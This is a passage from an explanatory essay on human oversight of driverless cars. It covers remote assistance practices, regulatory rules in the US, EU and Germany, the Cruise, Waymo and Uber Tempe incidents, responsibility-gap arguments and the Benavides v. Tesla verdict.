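In the review task, the final answers contained four more errors per hundred than the AI's own answers, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected far more than they introduced. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but people were much better at recognising birds than at the review task, and so presumably better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

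*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the averages from the same analysis. The pair outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. A human veto is therefore most useful for decisions that people already make better than the machine.

These results might have been out of date, since most of the experiments used older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the person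 and the AI working alone, by 0.35. However, only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked only a small sample of the agents' work themselves.

People who supervise a machine may accept its mistakes or override it when it is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with about 80% accuracy, but only 20% to 45% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. It also cites evidence that people discount correct AI advice. In another study, recruiters who received better AI advice examined applications less carefully and did worse than those given deliberately imperfect advice. Drivers also become less careful when they supervise very reliable automation.

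None of these experiments involved stopping a car, and most gave people more time than they would have in traffic. Time pressure probably makes corrections harder, so the results may overstate how useful a driver's override would be in an emergency. They may understate how useful an override would be in a slower situation where the person has seen something the car's sensors cannot detect, because in many experiments the human and the machine had the same information.

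Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better when they divided the work. The result was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain it, but it fits the aviation cases well. The rule after Überlingen lets TCAS, which has current information about both aircraft, choose whether to climb or descend, and leaves the crew to judge whether they can safely comply. In a car, the same division would let the machine control emergency braking, while a person who knows that the road ahead is flooded could tell it to take another route.

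## Who decides when there is no driver on board

When nobody is in the driver's seat, the people who might still overrule the car are a passenger in the back, a police officer or road worker in the street, and an employee of the operating company, who may be in another country. Each has some power over the car, but less than a driver would have. Even someone who knows that the road ahead is flooded can help only if there is a way to send that information to the car.

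### How a remote-assistance call works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises or approves while the vehicle drives itself, whereas in remote driving that person steers and brakes. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, presents the findings.

All seven companies told the senator that the vehicle can refuse a worker's advice. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote that a truck acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Motional's reply gives the clearest account of a call. Suppose one of its cars reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls:

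1. The car detects that it cannot resolve the situation and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends the worker information about the scene, with a proposed plan.
3. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked lane.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.
5. If the worker cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send somebody to it.

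Waymo's cars often request help without stopping, even when they could continue safely. According to Waymo's reply, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question by itself before the answer arrives. In one example Waymo gave, a car delayed taking a path suggested by a worker because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The worker in these calls can approve or suggest an action but has no general veto. A veto requires somebody to be watching, and Waymo's workers do not monitor the cars. They work in a pool, answering a request from one car and then the next request from another. The software therefore determines which decisions reach a human, so whoever set the conditions for requesting help has more influence over the car than the worker who answers.

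### When a distant person can drive

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets remote workers drive its cars, and only as a last resort, to move a car that is stuck in a bad position. A worker can take control only if the car is stationary and its automated driving system grants access, and can then drive it at up to about 16 km/h.

When a Waymo car has stopped in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at about 3 km/h, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that it had used this tool only in training. The company does not count it as remote driving, which it says some American and Chinese competitors use.

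The distinction matters because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in that time, so a remote driver would be steering from an outdated image. At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, the car travels 1.3 metres.

| Company | Where the workers are | One-way delay | Can workers drive the vehicle? |
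|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 3 km/h tool |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, up to about 16 km/h |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No |
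| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas | Not disclosed | No |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk for remote assistance too, and criticizes Waymo for the slower connection to the Philippines. This is one of the report's weaker points. A remote worker takes seconds to look at the scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. A car that needed that worker's help to avoid an imminent collision would be unsafe even with an instant connection.

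The office has a better case on qualifications. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

### How much help the cars need

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its workers help the vehicles. Waymo said that about 70 workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Human Progress, a commentary site, regards this as hard data showing that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

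The ratio of cars to remote workers is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, so there was one hour of remote work for every 340 miles. If a call takes 30 seconds, a worker who is always busy can answer 120 in an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. If the workers are idle most of the time, the real figure might be one call in several hundred miles. The staffing is compatible with either rate, and only the figure that the companies are withholding would show which is correct. The ratio does rule out that people are secretly driving the cars, since one person cannot drive 43 cars at once.

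Human Progress also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. The number of vehicles affects what kind of power an operator can have. An operator responsible for three cars could watch them all and intervene without being asked, at least when little is happening, but nobody can do that for 43 cars.

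### Wrong answers and too many questions

The companies' main safeguard against bad advice is that the car can reject it. This safeguard failed when a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the case.

The failure shows that the car's veto protects less well against wrong answers about what the car is looking at than against bad advice about where to drive. If a worker suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can reject it because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when the car requests information about something it cannot interpret, it has little basis for noticing that the answer is wrong.

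A company could ask two workers each important question and have the car stay put if they disagree. If each is wrong once in 100 answers and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller because both workers would see the same video, and a blurred or badly framed picture could mislead them both.

Law professor Matthew Wansley's essay *Backroom Drivers*, forthcoming in a Harvard law journal, examines the remote workers who assist autonomous vehicles. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), these workers have a safety-critical role whether or not they can operate the controls. They help with police activity, construction and extreme weather, but they also add risks from slow or broken connections, surges of requests, misunderstandings of the scene and fatigue.

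Surges in requests for help are a particular problem because they tend to come when help is most needed. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation before crossing the dark junctions. The requests came faster than workers could answer them, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. If 500 cars sent a request at once, and 70 workers took 30 seconds over each, the last car would wait four minutes. By then, many of the other cars would have reached another dark junction and might have sent another request.

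A broken connection should be less serious, because the companies design their vehicles to stop safely without help. Aurora says that a truck would, for example, pull off the freeway if its request went unanswered. That works for one truck beside a wide shoulder, but less well for dozens of cars in narrow streets during a disaster, when the mobile network may fail for all of them at once and fire engines need to get through.

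Wansley wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm, but let companies choose how to manage them. The essay proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing (electronically closing an area to driverless cars). Waymo has already paid for an independent audit of its remote assistance, but that audit checked whether the company followed an industry standard. An adversarial auditor would presumably try to make the system fail, for example by showing workers ambiguous scenes or sending hundreds of requests at once.

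Senator Markey prefers fixed standards. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), he has asked the US road safety agency NHTSA to investigate and has announced a bill covering the workers' location and qualifications, the delay, and reporting. A limit on delay would not have helped at the dark junctions, whereas an emergency simulation might well have exposed the shortage of workers. But compulsory reporting is a good idea, because without it nobody outside the companies can tell how much the cars depend on people.

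### When the car acts before anyone has looked

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, which is normally sensible after a minor crash. The woman was trapped underneath, and the taxi dragged her about six metres.

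California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise lost both its permit to carry passengers without a driver and its permit to test without one. Cruise also recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

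A remote worker could have prevented the dragging only if the car had stayed still until the worker had seen what happened. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach a worker in about 100 milliseconds, but its cars pull over after a collision with or without the worker's confirmation. Waymo's sensors may be much better than Cruise's at detecting a person under the car, but a Waymo car can still start to move before any human has looked.

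Requiring approval makes more sense here than almost anywhere else in driving. Waiting ten seconds on a city street does little harm, but a car that moves off with somebody underneath could kill them. The balance may be different on a freeway, where a car stopped in a fast lane is likely to be hit from behind. A designer could therefore require a worker's approval on slow streets and let the car move by itself on fast ones, unless there are signs that it has hit a person.

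### Driving into a closed freeway

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 had a different cause. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no obvious reason to request help.

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the company recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp closure signs or into closed work zones. Waymo suspended freeway driving in May 2026 and began resuming it in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

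On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway driving in its other cities too.

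After similar incidents in May, Waymo had said that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure is weak evidence of how safely they handle closed freeways, because most of those zones are presumably on ordinary streets, where cars drive much more slowly and a mistake is less likely to kill a road worker.

The DMV was the only body involved whose decision the cars could not reject. It acted six days after the closure incident, far too slowly to protect anyone in the path of a particular car, but its order applied to the whole fleet at once. Waymo's good overall crash record did not prevent the ban, nor should it have, because the DMV restricted only the roads where the cars had repeatedly failed. The cars continue to operate on California's city streets.

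### What a passenger can do

One of the cars that entered a freeway work zone in May had passengers on board. One of them wrote, in a post quoted by SFist (2026), that the car drove through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police, and that he "felt utterly helpless". According to SFist, a second video shows that a remote operator had taken over the car shortly before. Waymo says its staff cannot drive the cars, so the operator had probably given the car advice.

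A passenger in a driverless taxi can usually change the destination, call the company or press a pull-over button. The button sends a request to the automated driving system, which then looks for a suitable place to stop. On a quiet street, this may take a few seconds. On a freeway without a shoulder, the car may have to continue to the next exit, which takes more than a minute at 100 km/h if the exit is 2 kilometres away.

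A button that stopped the car at once could leave it in a dangerous position in a fast lane, and a child or a drunk or angry passenger could misuse it. But a button that makes the car find a safe place before stopping is least useful when the car has misunderstood where it is. In a closed work zone, the car may keep driving while it looks for a place its software classifies as safe, even though the passenger can see that the immediate danger is to the people working ahead.

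Talking to the company does not always solve the problem quickly either. In a case American media reported in January 2025, a Waymo on its way to an airport repeatedly circled a car park in Arizona while the passenger, Mike Johns, asked a support worker on the phone to stop it. Waymo said the delay was about five minutes. Nobody was in danger, but neither the passenger nor the employee seemed able to stop the car straight away.

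Sometimes a passenger needs a stopped car to move. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed put because it would not drive towards people. A human driver might have edged forward or reversed, but a button that let passengers do the same would also let them use the car to threaten pedestrians. A fast connection to a remote worker who can see the street, speak to the people outside and call the police would be safer.

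California requires Waymo to have a passenger safety plan that the state accepts. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated plan in August, after Waymo expanded its service area and introduced a new vehicle. Such plans would be a good place to set a maximum time for answering a passenger's call.

Future passengers may not have a brake pedal within reach. In June 2026, NHTSA moved to end the requirement for a manual brake in vehicles with automated driving systems, according to *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* (Chemello, 2026). These vehicles will still need brakes, and the agency will establish new test procedures to check that they brake safely. Zoox already runs vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals under an exemption.

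Removing the brake pedal makes no practical difference to a passenger in the back seat. It matters more to someone who might have sat in front and braked as the car approached a line of cones. The earlier evidence on takeovers suggests that few people would brake in time in a sudden emergency, and that some would brake needlessly. But if regulators remove the pedal, they have more reason to require a stop button that works promptly, particularly at low speeds, where an abrupt stop is unlikely to hurt anyone.

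### Orders from police and road workers

Police officers have legal authority over traffic, and a human driver must obey them even if they wave cars through a red light. An officer's order has no effect on a driverless car until the car recognises it. The car on Highway 280 encountered what Americans call a traffic break, in which patrol vehicles slow or hold back everything behind them. A human driver understands this from the flashing lights and the way the patrol cars are moving, but software may detect only slow vehicles with space beside them.

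The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving systems cover such cases, but countries are still negotiating the guidance on how to apply them. One proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the system to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from "road-safety agents". Examples include orders to pull over, give way, stay off a particular road and not overtake, the last of which is the order police gave from their patrol cars on Highway 280. Agents might give these instructions with lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs.

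Under this proposal, the car must detect the instruction but does not have to carry it out alone. It could hand control to a fallback user, if it has one. A manufacturer could also rely on remote intervention or let the officer get in and drive. A competing change request in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would make the system responsible for both detecting the instruction and responding to it. It would also delete the examples of remote intervention, because UN members are discussing that subject in the next phase of their work. A later proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would accept switching the system off as an appropriate response if this allows somebody to comply by other means.

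Making the system responsible for responding is the better rule for urgent orders. An officer who holds up a hand because a child is in the road needs the car to stop immediately, whether or not a remote worker is free. For an unusual order, such as to reverse down a street to let a fire engine out, human help is reasonable, and a few seconds' delay will seldom matter. The guidance could distinguish the two by requiring every car to obey stop orders without human help.

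Cars that obey strangers also create a security problem, because anyone can buy a reflective vest and hold up a hand. A false order to stop is usually a nuisance, but a false order to turn into an alley could be the start of a robbery. This is another reason to have cars stop automatically when signaled and to have a person check more unusual instructions.

California now lets officials dealing with an emergency close an area to driverless cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cars inside must leave, and no others may enter. The order goes to the company, so it does not depend on a car's ability to read gestures. A 2024 state law gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. This is very close to Wansley's proposal for emergency geofencing.

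An electronic closure works well for a wildfire or a large police operation. It would be less useful for an accident that happened thirty seconds ago, when the first officer on the scene has no time to message several companies. Road workers could benefit more, because freeway authorities usually plan closures in advance. If they published those closures in a form that cars had to follow, a car could stay out without recognising every cone. A crew that changed its plans at short notice would still depend on the car's sensors.

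### Approval from a distance in Europe

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles defines the remote worker's powers more precisely than the American companies do. A "remote intervention operator" has the same powers as the on-board operator, such as confirming a manoeuvre at a standstill, if it is safe to use them remotely. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive it there.

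The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original wording would not allow Tesla's form of remote driving in these vehicles, or let a worker approve a manoeuvre while the vehicle was moving, as can happen with Waymo. Requiring the vehicle to stop first gives the worker more time to think but would also leave more vehicles standing in the road.

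The manufacturer must also tell the approval authority which conditions trigger a request to the operator. This requirement is less conspicuous but may be more important, because it lets regulators examine when the system should stop making decisions without human input, which American companies largely keep to themselves. Regulators could ask, for instance, whether a line of cones across an empty lane would trigger a request.

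Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since 2021, requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person, not a company. The supervisor can deactivate the system at any time, after which the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and may look after more than one.

German law also requires a vehicle to stop safely if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. The vehicle must then propose a manoeuvre and give the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not perform it. The vehicle therefore moves only if the supervisor decides that breaking the rule is justified and the vehicle's own system determines that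 the way is clear, and neither can overrule the other.

This division is sensible for a stationary vehicle because each side decides what it can probably judge better. The division would not have stopped a car from entering a closed freeway unless the car had recognised the closure. Naming a natural person also makes it easier to know whom to ask about a bad decision, but it does not ensure that the person had enough time or information to make a good one. Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has also allowed remote driving on a trial basis, where a person outside the vehicle really is its driver.

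### Putting a person back in the driver's seat

Minneapolis considered a much simpler answer, the "Workers Drive Minneapolis" proposal of September 2026. It would have required driverless taxi companies to keep a licensed driver within immediate reach of the controls at all times and to pay the driver at least the minimum wage. Its sponsor, council member Robin Wonsley, said it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation (Hughes, 2026, *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*).

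Supporters of the proposal pointed out that driverless cars elsewhere had blocked emergency services, passed stopped school buses and driven through a police stop. A rideshare driver added that drivers help elderly passengers with their shopping and get drunk passengers home safely. Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles".

Waymo's description is fair. Its 3,000 cars provided about 400,000 trips a week in February, or 133 trips per car. If each car is in service for 100 hours a week, a monitor for each car would spend about 45 minutes per trip, including the time the car spends waiting and driving between passengers. At an assumed wage of $17 an hour, that would add nearly $13 to the cost of each trip. A company that had to pay this would have little reason to replace ordinary taxis.

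The proposed monitor would have little chance of preventing a sudden collision, because people who supervise a very reliable car tend to stop paying attention. But most of the failures that the supporters listed develop slowly enough for a person to notice. Someone in the driver's seat would probably see that the police had closed the road, and could move a stalled car out of a fire engine's way without waiting for a remote worker. Unlike the remote worker, the monitor could act without a request from the car.

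The argument about jobs is separate. A city may reasonably want to protect drivers from losing their income, but paying them to watch a car drive itself is an expensive way to do it, and the work would be dull. If jobs are the main aim, a tax on driverless trips could support the same people without requiring them to sit in the cars.

The council approved the ordinance on 1 October, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, saying that it "doesn't make sense" (Longworth 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). The council failed to override the veto two weeks later on a 7–5 vote (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). The ordinance's supporters plan to try again. A narrower rule would be easier to defend, for example one that required a monitor only during a company's first months in the city, or on the kinds of road where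 its cars had recently failed.

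## Who is responsible if no human decided

Putting a human monitor in the driver's seat also gives the public somebody to blame if the car kills a pedestrian. Some philosophers see this as a reason to leave the final decision to a human. They argue that if a machine chooses the fatal action, there may be nobody who is responsible for the death.

Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. The argument goes roughly as follows:

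1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have known what might happen.
2. When a machine acts on rules it has learned for itself, its makers and users can neither predict nor control its actions well enough.
3. Nobody may therefore be to blame for the harm such a machine does.

Matthias thought society would have to face the responsibility gap, because giving up learning machines was unrealistic. But in 2007 Robert Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for a war crime. The same reasoning applied to cars would require a human to make any decision that could kill somebody, though Sparrow later argued for a ban on human driving.

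### How large the gap is

The first premise is hard to dispute as an account of blame, but people often have more control and knowledge than the second premise implies. A person can be responsible for a crash because of a choice made long before it, as the tracing condition allows. Blame also doesn't require exact predictions. An owner who knows their dog is aggressive can be blamed for letting it off the lead, even if they couldn't predict whom it would bite.

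Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that go on learning while people use them. Driverless cars do most of their learning before release. The manufacturer trains and tests the software, then releases a fixed version, so it can hold back a version that performs badly. But no company can test every situation, and a car may crash because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody would be to blame for that crash, so a responsibility gap remains, though it is smaller than Matthias's argument implies.

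Human drivers also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, for example when a healthy person has a first heart attack at the wheel. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and nobody is to blame for 40 of them. Driverless cars making the same journeys cause 20 deaths, and nobody is to blame for 15. The share of deaths for which nobody is to blame rises from 40% to 75%, but their number falls from 40 to 15. Insisting on human drivers to avoid a responsibility gap would mean accepting 80 more deaths a year, including 25 more for which nobody is to blame.

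### Accepting responsibility beforehand

A person or company can also agree in advance to take responsibility for what a machine does. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could do this for an autonomous weapon. In the same year, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself.

A promise like Volvo's can create a duty to pay, explain and repair, and it gives the company a strong reason to find faults before the cars go on sale. But it can't make anyone guilty, just as a person doesn't become guilty by offering to serve someone else's prison sentence.

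Compensation does not require guilt. Under strict liability, the injured person has to show what caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that users of autonomous cars could share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all take part in an activity that puts others at risk.

Financial compensation will not satisfy everyone. In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap". He argued that people want to see a wrongdoer punished, but there may not be one when a robot causes a crash. He warned that people may then look for a scapegoat.

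### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. Public discussion focused much more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

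Elish's worry is almost the opposite of Matthias's. A rule that a human must have the final decision ensures there is somebody to prosecute, even if that person had only a second to act. The public may well accept this. In the blame experiments described at the start, participants blamed the machine much less when a human shared control of the car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system hit her at about 63 km/h and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was alone in it. The federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence from the car's data:

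| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
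| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

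Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car gave no alert. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s². Otherwise, it would slow down gently rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

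By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 30 km/h. The real reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force.

The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results with a real car and a dummy. Uber solved the radar problem within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency.

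Vasquez was supposed to catch whatever the software missed. According to the investigators, her phone streamed a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

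Uber had made such a lapse more likely. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It had no safety division. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though the company had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, so none of this was a finding of guilt.

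### Who answered for the death

Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so it asked Polk, a prosecutor from another county, to decide whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County to consider charges against others.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers disputed the investigators' account, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that a crash was inevitable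 once Uber put operators in the cars alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, as Fortune (2019) reported. It resumed testing on a short loop in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, the driverless truck company.

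The outcome does not fit the theory of a responsibility gap. The software's behavior was unusual in detail, but it followed from decisions that people at Uber could have made differently. They approved the braking delay, accepted the loss of Volvo's braking, and removed the second operator. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so it was foreseeable that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

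The moral crumple zone fits better, but not perfectly. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect a person in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. But her job was to watch the road, and doing so would have given her at least two seconds to respond. She was not helpless, and it was right to hold her responsible for looking away. It was unfair that she alone faced criminal charges for a death that several people's decisions had made more likely. Her job was also one that people are known to do badly, as the investigators pointed out.

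### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury later divided the blame for a fairly similar crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo on 25 April 2019, using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system (pre-trial ruling, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025).

On that road, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 72 km/h. McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 100 km/h, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and its emergency brakes did not activate. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

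The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking. McGee had pressed the pedal no more than a fifth of the way down, far short of a kick-down. If that was enough to disable the braking, the car's design treated the movement of his foot as an informed choice, even though he was searching the floor for a phone.

Tesla had strong arguments against McGee. He admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, that he knew the car would not stop for signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 300 metres away. About a minute earlier, the car had also displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

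But Tesla also knew a good deal about the danger. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let drivers use it on country roads like this one. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. McGee said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

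The judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to a jury. She reasoned that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had cleared Tesla. The driver in that case had been drinking, whereas the victims in Key Largo had no part in operating the car.

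On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. This implies that the jury valued their losses at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee, who was not a defendant, had already settled with the victims.

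Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Tesla North, *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict*, 2025). The judge refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then took the case to the regional federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists it as pending.

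Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

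Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. This argument is weak by itself because a company's share of the fault doesn't determine how serious its misconduct was. A company that causes a third of a harm through a risk it knew about may deserve punishment more than one that causes all of it by an honest mistake. The foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, matters more and depends largely on what Tesla knew about drivers like McGee.

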